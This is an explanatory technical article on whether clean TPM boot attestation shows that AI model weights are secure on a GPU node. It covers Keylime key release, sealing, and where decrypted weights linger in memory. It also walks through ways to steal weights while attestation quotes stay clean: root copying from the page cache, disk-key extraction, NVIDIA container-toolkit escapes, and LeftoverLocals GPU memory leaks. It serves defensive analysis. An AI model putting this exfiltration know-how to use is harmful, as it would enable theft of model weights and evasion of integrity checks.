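# Does a clean boot attestation show that model weights are secure on a node?

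## What a clean boot attestation says, and the claim built on it

Boot attestation lets one computer give another signed evidence of the firmware and software it loaded at startup. Operators use it on routers, laptops and cloud servers, and now on the servers that run large AI models. The most valuable data on those AI servers are usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer, so a careful developer stores them encrypted. But an ordinary server cannot compute with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them into memory before the model can answer anything.

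A clean boot attestation is good evidence of how a node (one server in a cluster) started. People may also take it as evidence for the broader claim that the decrypted weights on the node are safe. How much the attestation shows depends on how the machine produces it.

### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Firmware stored on the motherboard runs first and sets up the hardware. It then loads a small program called the bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel starts everything else. Malicious code at any stage controls every later stage.

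In a measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before handing control to it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. The stage then sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component with Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which each hold one hash.

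Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that record the boot. It can only "extend" them. The chip's specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), defines the operation: the chip joins the new data to the register's current value, hashes the two together, and replaces the old value with the result. When the new data are the hash of a software component, the rule is

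```
PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))
```

where H is the hash function and || means "followed by". For a register that starts at zero and records three components, the chain runs:

```
after the firmware:    P1 = H(0  || H(firmware))
after the bootloader:  P2 = H(P1 || H(bootloader))
after the kernel:      P3 = H(P2 || H(kernel))
```

The final value P3 depends on all three components and on their order. In a toy version with small numbers, H multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. If the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 45 and 70, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 29, then 96. If an attacker alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 46, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 30, then 30 again, and anyone who expects 96 sees the difference.

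The toy rule also shows why the real function has to be one-way. By the time the kernel is measured, the altered bootloader is running and can report any number it likes. If it reports 39 instead of 70, the register still ends up at 96. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a correcting number. The malicious bootloader can misreport everything that comes after it, but the firmware recorded the bootloader's own hash before it ran, and the bootloader can't undo that record without restarting the machine.

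No earlier stage can check the first measurement. The code that makes it is a "root of trust", which the TPM specification defines as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, add that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee that this code is trustworthy. Their document covers routers, switches and firewalls, but the mechanism is the same on a server.

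Real machines spread the measurements over several registers. By convention, registers 0 and 1 hold the initial firmware and its settings, 2 and 3 the drivers for add-in cards, 4 and 5 the program that loads the operating system, and 8 and 9 whatever that loader measures. One register may combine thousands of measurements, so the node also keeps an event log that lists them one by one. The log is unsigned, but it doesn't need a signature because anyone can replay its hashes through the extend rule and check whether the result equals the register.

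### The quote and the verifier

The registers are useful to an outsider only if the node cannot misreport them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard names for the three parties in the usual arrangement. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by admitting the machine to a network. In one of the paper's use cases, a manufacturer's service holds a machine-learning model and hands over the model or its decryption key after the device passes attestation.

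The exchange begins when the verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it to the node. The TPM puts this number together with the current register values and signs the package with a private key that never leaves the chip. The signed package is the quote. The node returns it along with the event log, and the verifier makes four checks:

- The signature must come from a TPM key that the verifier associates with this particular node.
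- The random number must be the one it just sent, which stops the node from replaying an old quote.
- The log, replayed through the extend rule, must reproduce the signed register values.
- The entries in the log must match the verifier's reference values, the hashes of software it accepts as known-good.

A quote that passes all four is a clean boot attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues explain that the random number shows only that the machine signed the evidence after the verifier chose the number. The signed values may be much older. Suppose a node boots on 1 March and a verifier asks for a quote on 31 March. The new signature covers boot measurements that are thirty days old. If someone took over the kernel in memory on 15 March, registers 0 to 9 still hold their 1 March values.

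Linux can keep measuring files after boot. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs open them and extends register 10. This adds to the record, but it still covers files only at the moment they are accessed. Fedorkow and colleagues include it in their scheme but leave continuous checking of a running system's memory to other researchers because, they say, it makes the problem considerably larger.

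### An example node

An example node has eight GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, each with 141 GB of memory, for a total of 1,128 GB. The model's weights take up 600 GB, or 75 GB per GPU if the operator splits them evenly, and the rest of the memory holds intermediate results. A network card connects the node to the cluster at 400 gigabits per second.

After the boot, the node fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and decrypts them. For a while, a readable copy sits in main memory. If the operating system decrypts the weights as it reads the disk, a readable copy can also remain in the page cache, the part of memory that holds the contents of recently read files. The software then copies the weights into the GPUs, where they stay while the model runs, often for weeks. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a guide for the US National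 Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most encryption products protect stored data but leave it exposed during use.

The network card can move 50 GB per second, so 600 GB can leave the node in 12 seconds. An intruder who manages only one per cent of that speed needs 20 minutes.

### The inference and its four assumptions

The verifier checked that the node booted known-good software. People would like to conclude from this that the weights in the node's memory cannot leak, but that conclusion requires four more assumptions.

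- *Genuine evidence*: the quote comes from this node, and its measurements truthfully record what the node loaded.
- *Lasting state*: the state that the boot measurements describe still holds while the weights are in memory.
- *Sufficient software*: the known-good software has no flaw that an attacker can exploit and no authorised way to copy the weights out.
- *Full coverage*: the measurements include every component that can reach the weights.

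The designers of attestation have worked hardest on the assumption that the evidence is genuine. A compromised device can try to pass off a healthy device's quote as its own, and a pair of certificates guards against this by tying the signing key and the device's identity to the same serial number. A thief can also move a properly programmed TPM into a counterfeit machine. Fedorkow and colleagues concede that a verifier may then be unable to tell the counterfeit from the real machine, and they ask owners to provide some physical defence. According to *Attestation Security*, the security documentation of the open-source verifier Keylime, nothing in a TPM's operation ensures that the log entries describe what happened. The chip attests to what the firmware and bootloader sent it, so the log is reliable only if they report accurately. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM itself is often software.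 No certification programme exists for such virtual TPMs, and the customer typically has to rely on the cloud provider's assurance that they behave correctly.

Even genuine evidence describes only a past state of the machine. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal of attestation as assurance that software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started", and Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state can change immediately after it has produced its evidence. An attacker can change what the machine does without adding a new program. In return-oriented programming, one of the runtime attacks that Bartock and colleagues describe, the attacker uses a memory error to overwrite the addresses to which running functions return, so that the machine runs fragments of already loaded code in an order the attacker chooses. The files on disk and the program code in memory keep their old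 hashes, because only the order of execution has changed, and no boot measurement covers that. Bartock and colleagues cite a figure that memory errors make up about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that security updates fix each year.

"Known-good" means only that somebody put the hash on a list. Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit, and that a single bad software push can make a whole fleet unsafe, however trustworthy the hardware. Keylime describes attackers who replaced a bootloader with an earlier, vulnerable release that still carried a valid vendor signature. A verifier catches this only if its reference values are limited to current bootloaders.

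The sufficient-software assumption can also fail when the software has no flaws. The software on a node may include a backup job that copies model files to storage, a debugging tool that dumps memory, or a remote login for administrators. All of these can be on the list of approved programs and work as intended. Somebody with a stolen administrator password could use them to copy the weights out. This requires no bug and no change to the boot state, so the next quote would be as clean as the first.

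Full coverage is harder on an AI server than on a simple machine because many of the server's parts are themselves computers. The GPUs and network card run firmware, as does the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to switch the server on and off and repair it remotely. Register 2 records the start-up drivers that the main processor runs on behalf of add-in cards. Firmware that a card runs on its own processor can be missing from that record, and it then needs separate evidence. Birkholz and colleagues treat such machines as composite devices. In their example of a large router with many slots, each slot produces evidence, a main slot collects it, and the router's trustworthiness depends on the appraisal of all its parts. An eight-GPU node is similar, and a quote from the motherboard's TPM may cover only one of its parts.

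A single bug can break more than one of these assumptions. If the kernel has an exploitable bug at boot, the assumption that the measured software is sufficient to protect the weights is false from the start. If an attacker exploits that bug three weeks later, the assumption that the node remains in the state it booted into also becomes false.

### What a clean quote does to the probabilities

A small calculation, using figures invented for illustration, shows how much a clean quote should change anyone's mind about whether a node is compromised. In this example, 1 per cent of nodes have a boot compromise, where an attacker altered something in the measured start-up chain. Another 4 per cent have a runtime compromise, where an attacker gained control or read access after a normal start. The remaining 95 per cent have neither. The calculation assumes that no node has both kinds of compromise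 and that measurement is perfect, so a node with a boot compromise never produces a clean quote.

| State of the node | Before the quote | Chance of a clean quote | After a clean quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot compromise | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Runtime compromise | 4% | 100% | 4.04% |
| Neither | 95% | 100% | 95.96% |

Out of 10,000 nodes, 100 fail and 9,900 pass. All 400 nodes with a runtime compromise are among those that pass, so they make up 4/99 of the passing nodes, or about 4.04 per cent. This is slightly higher than the original 4 per cent only because the 100 failing nodes have been removed from the total.

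Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A node with an intruder in its memory and a node without one went through the same boot and hold the same boot measurements, so both always produce the clean quote. The odds between them therefore stay at 4 to 95 after the quote. Requesting the same quote again an hour later or using a better TPM doesn't change those odds. If the measurement missed one boot compromise in ten, the chance of a runtime compromise after a clean quote would still be about 4.04 per cent.

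The result depends on the mix of threats. If the two figures were swapped, so that boot compromise had a 4 per cent chance and runtime compromise 1 per cent, a clean quote would cut the total chance of compromise from 5 per cent to 1/96, about 1.04 per cent. The swapped figures may fit an operator who has just received servers through a doubtful supply chain. The table is more likely to fit an operator whose nodes have run for weeks, with many users and a lot of software exposed to the network.

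### The case for boot attestation

The 1 per cent that the quote removes is worth removing, because other tools are worst at finding these compromises. Bartock and colleagues give the example of LoJax, malware discovered in August 2018 that lives in the motherboard's firmware. It survives reinstalling the operating system, and standard virus scans that run from the kernel do not detect it. In a cloud, such an infection can force the operator to rebuild or replace servers one at a time, which can take weeks. Bartock and colleagues called these attacks rare but increasing.

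A scanner that starts after the malware relies on the compromised machine to report on itself. Fedorkow and colleagues call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem, where malicious software subverts a device and also keeps it from reporting the fact. Measured boot gets around this because the earlier stage records the implant's hash before the implant runs, and the signing key sits in a chip, the TPM, from which the implant cannot extract it. Keylime is designed to reach the correct verdict even when an adversary fully controls the network and the node's file system and memory, though not the TPM or the software that takes the measurements. Few other checks on a server attempt that much. Most of them also run on top of the kernel, so they are more useful once someone has established which kernel is running.

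Boot attestation also makes it harder for runtime attackers to keep their access. A restart clears the node's memory, so an intruder present only in memory has to break in again. To survive the restart, the intruder has to change the disk or firmware, and any change within the measured chain will show up in the next quote. This is a serious obstacle for a spy who wants access for a year, but much less of one for a thief of weights, who needs access only once, for as long as the copy takes.

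## Releasing a decryption key to an attested server

An operator can keep the weights encrypted on the node's disk and have a separate service release the decryption key only after a verifier accepts the node's quote. This is called attestation-gated key release. It works on an ordinary GPU server with a TPM and doesn't require a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed so that the rest of the machine can't read its memory. Keylime, the open-source verifier, lists three uses for its verdicts: releasing keys, raising alerts and authenticating workloads.

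### From enrolment to key delivery

Keylime consists of four programs. An agent runs on the node and communicates with its TPM, a registrar records each node's TPM keys, and a verifier checks the quotes. The operator manages everything through a command-line tool called the tenant.

When the agent starts, it has the TPM create an attestation key, which will sign the quotes. It sends the registrar the public half of this key and of the endorsement key, which identifies the individual TPM. To check that both keys belong to the same chip, the registrar encrypts a random challenge that only a TPM holding both keys can decrypt. The agent returns a hash of its own identifier, keyed with the recovered challenge. The operator can then enrol the node. The tenant can check the endorsement key's certificate against a list of trusted TPM manufacturers, and it gives the verifier a policy specifying which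 boot measurements and file hashes to accept.

These steps show that the quotes come from a genuine TPM, but not which server the TPM is in. The certificate doesn't name a server, and the agent reports its own identifier. According to Keylime, none of the three other programs verifies the node's identity by default. An operator who wants the key to reach a particular server has to compare the endorsement key with an inventory or use an identity certificate from the server's manufacturer. Otherwise, an outsider could register a machine under an expected name and boot the approved software on it. If the operator then enrolled that machine, the key would be sent to hardware the outsider owns.

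Keylime's *Secure Payloads* describes how a secret reaches an enrolled node. The tenant encrypts the secret with a fresh key K and splits K into two shares, U and V. V is a random string as long as K, and U is the bitwise exclusive-or of the two, which has a 1 wherever K and V differ. With four-bit keys:

```
K           = 1011
V (random)  = 0110
U = K XOR V = 1101
K = U XOR V = 1011
```

U = 1101 alone reveals nothing about K, because each of the sixteen possible keys goes with one equally likely value of V. The tenant sends U and the encrypted secret to the agent and gives V to the verifier. The verifier then asks the node for a quote and checks it against the policy. If the quote passes, the verifier sends V, and the agent combines the shares, decrypts the secret and writes it to an in-memory directory. If the quote fails, the verifier keeps V, and the node can't decrypt the secret with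 U alone. The split also means that an intruder who steals the verifier's database gets V without U.

Current releases keep this design. The documentation for release 7.14.2, dated 3 June (Keylime, 2026), describes the same two shares as the page for release 7.0.0. This description applies to the default mode, in which the verifier contacts the agent. Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* covers an experimental mode in which the agent contacts the verifier and opens no network ports. The API calls that Keylime added for this mode handle sessions and attestations, and none delivers a key share.

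This channel is impractical for sending 600 GB of weights because the decrypted payload has to fit into the memory-backed directory. Keylime's documentation suggests an alternative that suits the example node better. The operator places the encrypted data on the node by other means, such as in a disk image, and uses the protocol only to supply the key.

Larger installations may use a key broker instead of Keylime. In the design Bartock and colleagues describe, the node's software detects that an image is encrypted and requests its key. An attestation service evaluates the node and forwards the request to the broker, with proof of the result. The broker checks the proof against the release policy and returns the key. It can also encrypt the key so that only that node's hardware can decrypt it, which protects the key in transit. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key ends up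 inside a confidential virtual machine, but on an ordinary node it ends up in memory that the kernel can read.

Both arrangements check the node before they release the key. The service would still release keys to the 400 nodes, out of 10,000 in the earlier calculation, that already have an intruder in memory. An operator can reduce that number by restarting each node just before it requests the key, since a restart removes intruders that live only in memory. The weights are still exposed to anyone who breaks in after the key arrives.

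### Sealing a key to the boot state

A TPM can also control the release of a key without a verifier, through a function called sealing. The owner gives the TPM the key and a policy that lists certain registers and their required values. The TPM encrypts the key with another key that never leaves the chip, then returns the encrypted copy, which the owner can store on an ordinary disk. When software later requests the key, the TPM compares the registers with the policy and releases the key only if they match.

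In the toy example from the previous section, a clean boot leaves the register at 96 and an altered bootloader leaves it at 30. If the owner seals the disk key to the value 96, the node with the altered bootloader can't decrypt its disk. This happens inside one machine, so it needs no network, and there is no key server for an attacker to break into.

Sealing is less flexible than a verifier, though. A routine kernel update changes the register values, so the owner has to seal the key again or use a more complex policy that accepts any values signed by a chosen authority. A bigger difference is that sealing doesn't stop the TPM from releasing the key if somebody steals the whole server. When the thief switches it on elsewhere, it boots the same approved software and the TPM unlocks the disk, although the thief still has to get past the running system's login or attack the hardware. With a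 verifier, the operator can remove the stolen server from the approved list before it requests the key.

The TPM will also release the key more than once. An intruder who gains control three weeks after a clean boot can have the TPM unseal the key again, because the registers still match. Careful designers prevent this by having the boot software extend the register once more as soon as the node has its key. If the software adds the measurement 5, the toy register moves from 96 to 71, and the TPM will not unseal the key again until the machine restarts. The intruder then has to look for the copy of the key that the TPM has already released.

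### Where the weights go after the release

Suppose the example node has received its key and starts loading the model. Linux usually encrypts whole disks with dm-crypt, a component that sits between the file system and the disk. It keeps the disk key, commonly 64 bytes long, in kernel memory as long as the disk is in use. Whenever a program reads the weights file, dm-crypt decrypts the data and passes it to the file system as plaintext.

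The kernel then keeps that content in the page cache in case another program reads it. It removes pages from the cache mainly when memory runs short. If the node has 2,000 GB of main memory, a full copy of the 600 GB file can stay there for weeks after the GPUs have received their own copy. Some programs avoid the cache by reading directly into their own memory.

Before the weights reach the GPUs, they pass through memory buffers belonging to the inference server (the program that runs the model) or the GPU driver. Some model formats let the inference server use the page cache as the buffer. Each GPU keeps its 75 GB of the weights until the inference server stops or unloads the model.

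Other copies can be made unintentionally. When main memory runs short, the kernel moves program memory, possibly including loading buffers, to a swap area on disk. Keylime's agent leaves its decrypted payload in a memory-backed tmpfs directory, which Linux can normally swap out too, so the disk key itself may end up on disk. After a crash, the system may save memory for engineers to study. A common setting for kernel crash dumps leaves out the page cache and program memory but keeps the kernel's own data, which include the disk key. A dump of the inference server can contain weights, and NVIDIA's tools can write GPU memory to a file after an error. Scripts that convert a model to another number format may also leave a complete temporary copy on an unencrypted scratch disk.

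The table lists these places. "Root" is the administrator account, which can do almost anything on a Linux machine. The last column shows what a thief would find after switching the node off and taking it away, once its memory has cleared.

| Place | What it holds | Who can read it while the node runs | What remains after power-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted disk, read directly | Ciphertext | Root, or anyone with access to the storage | Ciphertext |
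| Kernel memory | Disk key | Root | Nothing |
| Page cache | Readable weights | Root, and any account allowed to open the file | Nothing |
| Loading buffers | Readable weights | Root, and in some settings other programs under the same account | Nothing |
| GPU memory | Readable weights | The inference server, and root through that program or the driver | Nothing |
| Swap area | Parts of buffers, possibly the disk key | Root | The same data, unless the operator encrypts swap |
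| Crash dumps | Disk key or weights | Root, and anyone with access to the dump folder or server | The dump, unless it lies on an encrypted disk |
| Temporary files | Some or all of the weights | Root, and any account with permission | The files, unless they lie on an encrypted disk |

Reading any of these places doesn't change the boot registers, so the next boot quote is clean in every row of the table.

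Register 10, which Linux extends with file measurements after boot, may not help either. The demonstration policy in Keylime's documentation measures programs when they start, files that programs load as code, and kernel modules, but not data files that programs only read. If root copies the weights with the standard copy command, the log gains at most an entry for that command, whose hash is on the approved list. The policy also skips files on memory-backed file systems, so a copying tool that the intruder runs from such a directory leaves no entry.

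An operator could write a stricter policy that measures the weights file whenever a program opens it. But the inference server also has to open that file, and Linux normally records an unchanged file only once. The standard entry gives the file's name and hash but not the account that opened it. A thief who opens the file after the server would therefore add nothing to the log.

### Why disk encryption stops helping

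Bartock and colleagues explain that encryption of stored data typically protects a disk that no system has mounted from threats such as someone removing the drive. Once the node has mounted the disk, dm-crypt decrypts the weights file for every program that has permission to read it. Root has that permission, so an intruder with root access can copy the weights with one command, without finding the key.

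The key is still worth stealing. With a cap on outgoing traffic, copying 600 GB out of the node could take days, but the 64-byte key fits into a single network packet. A thief who has the key can get the encrypted file elsewhere, perhaps from a backup or a storage server that the operator guards less closely because everything on it is encrypted. This only works if those copies use the same key, which is a good reason to encrypt each node's copy with its own key.

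How easily root can obtain the key depends on the configuration. On some systems, a standard administrative command prints it. Newer systems often keep it in a part of the kernel that ordinary programs can't read, so the intruder has to read kernel memory. Bartock and colleagues list other ways to get keys from memory, including remote code execution, malicious administrators and badly protected virtual machine snapshots.

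They recommend hardware security modules, which are separate devices that store keys and carry out cryptographic operations so that the keys never enter the server's memory. This would prevent theft of the 64 bytes of key material. It protects the weights less, because the GPUs can only compute with decrypted weights, so the module has to return them to the node. Modules accessed over a network also add delay, and providers may charge for each transaction.

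An easier measure is to close the encrypted disk as soon as the GPUs have their copy. Closing it removes the key from kernel memory, and the operator can also empty the page cache and clear the loading buffers. If the node has made no incidental copies, the only readable weights left are those in GPU memory. An intruder then has to go through the inference server or the driver, which takes more skill than copying a file. The drawback is that the node needs a new key release every time it reloads the model, but that also gives the verifier another chance to refuse.

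### What revoking a key can still do

When Keylime's verifier finds that a node no longer meets its policy, it can send a signed revocation notice to the other nodes. Small scripts on those nodes then act on it, for example by rejecting the failed node's certificate or blocking its network traffic. According to Keylime, these scripts are not intended for the failed node, because a compromised machine can ignore the notice.

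Its documentation uses SSH keys, which let one server log in to another, to illustrate the problem. In the first version of the example, the failed node receives a notice and deletes its own SSH key, but the documentation warns that a compromised node can't be expected to do this. In the more realistic version, a second server removes the failed node's key from its list of accepted keys, so the key no longer works there even if an intruder keeps it.

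Revocation doesn't make a stolen, readable copy of model weights lose its value, because the thief can run it without authorization from any other machine.

Linux disk encryption usually uses two keys. The key that the service releases decrypts a second key, which is stored in encrypted form on the disk and encrypts the data. Replacing the released key is quick but leaves the second key unchanged, so a thief who copied the second key from kernel memory can still read the disk. To prevent this, the operator has to re-encrypt all 600 GB under a new second key. Even then, the thief can use the old key to decrypt any old copy of the encrypted data they kept.

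Revocation also doesn't interrupt a model that is already running, so the node keeps working until somebody stops it. The kernel doesn't contact the key service each time it reads the disk, and the GPUs already hold readable weights.

Revocation still lets the service refuse the node's key request the next time the node restarts or loads a model, so an intruder who survives in the firmware can't count on receiving the next version. If every node has its own key, the operator can cut off one node without changing the others.

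Blocking the node's traffic can also stop a theft partway through. An intruder who copies at one per cent of the network card's speed moves 0.5 GB per second. If the operator cuts the connection after five minutes, the intruder has 150 GB, a quarter of the model. But the operator first has to detect the theft by some means other than the boot measurements.

### What Keylime promises

Keylime's security documentation defines a successful attack as one that makes the verifier's reported verdict differ from the correct one. This includes passing a bad node and failing a good one, since a false failure could shut down other systems that rely on the verdict. The definition doesn't cover an intruder who copies weights from a node that meets its policy, because "pass" is still the correct verdict for that node.

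That definition allows for an attacker who controls the node's memory, yet *Secure Payloads* recommends the delivery mechanism for data that need strong confidentiality. The recommendation is consistent with the definition only if no attacker is in the node's memory when the secret arrives. An attacker already in the memory of a cleanly booted node can wait for the verifier to send V and then read the assembled key. The Keylime documentation for SUSE's Linux system describes payloads as encrypted data for "healthy agents", but "healthy" can mean only that the node met the policy when the verifier checked it.

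Keylime's threat model excludes attacks that exploit a badly written policy, a wrong configuration or information missing from the logs, so users have to guard against these themselves. Its documentation describes the scripts it supplies for building a list of approved files as a starting point, not a complete solution, and advises users to build the list on an encrypted computer that is permanently cut off from the internet.

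Users also have to protect the administrators' certificates, because an administrator can change the policy that decides which nodes receive a key. Keylime warns against giving nodes a client certificate signed by the certificate authority that the verifier trusts. A node that presented such a certificate without its usual access token would count as an administrator, so an intruder on that node could loosen the policy.

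Bartock and colleagues go further than Keylime, writing that attestation reports, paired with key-release policies, can confirm that data have "only been accessed on compliant hardware". A key service's records can show which nodes received a key and that each had passed its check, but not where the data went afterwards. The records therefore support the statement only if no node leaked the key or the weights.

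The design supports the claim that a machine that fails the check cannot read weights at rest. A node with an altered bootloader gets no key, provided the policy covers the bootloader, and neither does a server that the operator has removed from the list. Someone who pulls a drive from the rack gets ciphertext. This holds as long as there is no unprotected copy of the key elsewhere and the node has left no readable weights in a swap area, a crash dump or a temporary file.

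## A container escape on an attested GPU server

An attacker can still steal the weights by breaking into a node after it passes the attestation check and receives its key. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into GPU servers through containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, which operators start from a file called an image. The host's kernel gives each container its own view of files and processes, so several customers can run programs on one node without seeing each other's. But the containers share that kernel, and a flaw in it or in the software that sets them up can let a program escape onto the host.

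### Flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit

An ordinary container can't use a GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of programs on the host, adds the GPU devices and driver files when a container starts. It runs with root privileges before some of the container's restrictions take effect, and it works on files that the image's creator chose.

On 1 September 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported a flaw in this step to NVIDIA, now catalogued as CVE-2024-0132. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024), dated 25 September, classes it as a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, meaning that an attacker can swap a file after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. An attacker who controls the image gains read access to the host's file system and can then take full control of the host.

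An attacker may need only read access to steal the weights, because disk encryption no longer hides files once the node has mounted the disk. If the attacker can see the part of the file system that holds the weights file, they can copy it without taking over the host.

NVIDIA learned of the second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, through a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. A helper program that runs as root on the host accepted settings from the container image that could make it run the attacker's code. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, a three-line build file was enough to produce an image that gained root on the host. From there, an attacker could steal the models of every other customer on the same hardware. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces it in full.

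Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another time-of-check time-of-use error in the toolkit, published on 1 July 2026. It lists code execution, higher privileges and data tampering as effects, but not data disclosure, although the severity score is based on a high loss of confidentiality.

The table compares the three. Severity scores run from 0 to 10. The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's tool for installing the toolkit across a cluster, and CDI (Container Device Interface) is an alternative way to connect devices to containers.

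| Flaw | Score | Affected toolkit versions | Affected GPU Operator versions | First fixed toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1, except in CDI mode | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2, later found incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7; before 1.17.5, only in CDI mode | Up to 25.3.0; before 25.3.0, only in CDI mode | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

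An attacker can exploit the first two flaws only if the node runs the attacker's container image. The risk is therefore highest at cloud services where customers bring their own containers. A developer that runs only its own images on its nodes is exposed mainly through its supply chain, for example if an engineer builds on a tampered public image. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no exploitation of the second flaw, according to its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*.

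The first flaw did work against live services. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presents Wiz's research on two commercial providers, Replicate and DigitalOcean, which then worked with Wiz and NVIDIA on fixes. Wiz found that in some clouds an attacker could take over a whole cluster that several customers shared. The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's stricter container sandbox. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as virtual machines.

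### Two clean quotes with a theft between them

Suppose the example node runs the inference server in one container and other jobs in several more. An attacker has tampered with the image for one of those jobs. The boot register in the table is the toy register from the first section, which ends at 96 after a clean boot.

| Time | Event | Boot register | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
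| Monday 09:00 | The node boots approved software | 96 | Nobody |
| Monday 09:05 | The first quote passes | 96 | Nobody |
| Monday 09:06 | The key service releases the disk key | 96 | Root and the inference server |
| Monday 09:30 | The GPUs hold the weights | 96 | Root and the inference server |
| Thursday 14:00 | The tampered container escapes and gains root | 96 | The attacker as well |
| Thursday 14:20 | The attacker has copied 600 GB at 0.5 GB per second | 96 | Anyone who receives the copy |
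| Thursday 15:00 | The second quote passes | 96 | Anyone who receives the copy |

The two quotes differ in their random numbers, their signatures and the TPM's clock readings. The boot register is the same in both because only an extend operation can change it, and the boot software performs those operations while the node starts. Thursday's escape misuses a program already on the disk and runs code in ordinary memory, without starting any new firmware, bootloader or kernel.

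With root rights, the attacker could extend the boot register by hand, but the next quote would then fail, and only a restart would return the value to 96. If the node's own software extends the register after the key release, as it would in a careful design, the value changes to 71. This happens on every healthy node, so the verifier expects 71 on Thursday and the compromised node's quote still passes.

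Linux's file measurements in register 10 might record the attacker's code as an unknown file. But unknown files are normal on a server that runs customers' images, because customers bring programs the operator has never seen.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with root on the host can read all the places in main memory and on disk that the previous section listed, including the page cache and the disk key. Slides from a March 2026 talk at SoCal Linux Expo outline a scenario in which one tenant escapes a container and takes another tenant's model weights from host memory. In Wiz's demonstration, the researchers could also watch network traffic and attach a debugger to running programs. The node may also store passwords and access tokens for the cluster's control systems, which the attacker could use to reach other nodes that hold the same model.

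If the operator closed the encrypted disk and emptied the page cache after loading, the main target left is GPU memory. This memory is separate from main memory, so the attacker can't read it as a file. But the inference server has legitimate access to it, and an attacker with a debugger can make the inference server copy the weights back into main memory. The link between a modern server GPU and the main processor carries tens of gigabytes per second, so copying the 75 GB on one GPU would take only a few seconds. The attacker could also tamper with the GPU driver, which controls all access to GPU memory.

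An attacker without root on the host has to get past the driver's separation of one GPU program from another, which driver flaws can weaken. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports on 14 flaws that NVIDIA fixed in May 2026. The worst had a severity score of 8.8, and another involved improper access to GPU resources on Windows and Linux.

### LeftoverLocals

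An older experiment, *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), showed that data can leak between GPU programs even when the attacker has no root rights. The data leaked through the GPU's "local memory", a small, fast store inside each group of cores for numbers that the cores are about to reuse. Some GPUs did not clear this store when a program finished, so the next program could read what was left.

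Sorensen and Khlaaf ran two programs in turn on each device. The first filled local memory with the number 123, and the second read the memory without writing to it and looked for 123. They tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. The leak also occurred between containers. Google observed it on some Imagination GPUs, although the one that Sorensen and Khlaaf tested did not leak. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected, and two Intel GPUs showed no leak.

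The main demonstration used an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. It has 84 groups of cores with 64 KB of local memory each, so one reading yields about 5.5 MB. The victim was running an open language model with about 7 billion parameters and roughly 33 layers. One reading per layer added up to about 181 MB per query, of which about 80 MB was weights.

Those 80 MB were far too little to rebuild the model. A layer could have hundreds of megabytes of weights, and only about 2.5 MB of them leaked. The attacker used the fragments to identify which public model the victim was running and could then download the complete weights. After that, the attacker needed only the 4 KB of numbers that enter the model's last layer. The attacker combined them with the downloaded weights to get the next piece of text, and repeated this to reproduce the model's answer with a few errors, such as "Facebook" in place of another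 company's name.

The experiment therefore recovered a model's outputs, not its full weights. The method needs a public copy of the model, so it would not work against a developer's secret model. Sorensen and Khlaaf also replaced one calculation routine in the victim's software with a more conventional one to simplify the demonstration. On the example node, 80 MB would be about 0.013 per cent of the weights.

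The result still matters for attestation because the leak required no change to the victim's machine. The GPU does not log reads of leftover memory, so a node could have leaked data for months while every attestation quote stayed clean.

The vendors responded at different speeds. Imagination released a fix in December 2023. Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices. AMD's devices were still affected at the start of February 2024, and the company was looking into remedies. One open-source AMD driver already cleared local memory, but in a separate step, so an attacker's program could run just before it. Sorensen and Khlaaf recommend that the GPU run a program and clear its local memory in one uninterrupted operation, or that operators avoid sharing GPUs.

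### Known-good hashes go out of date

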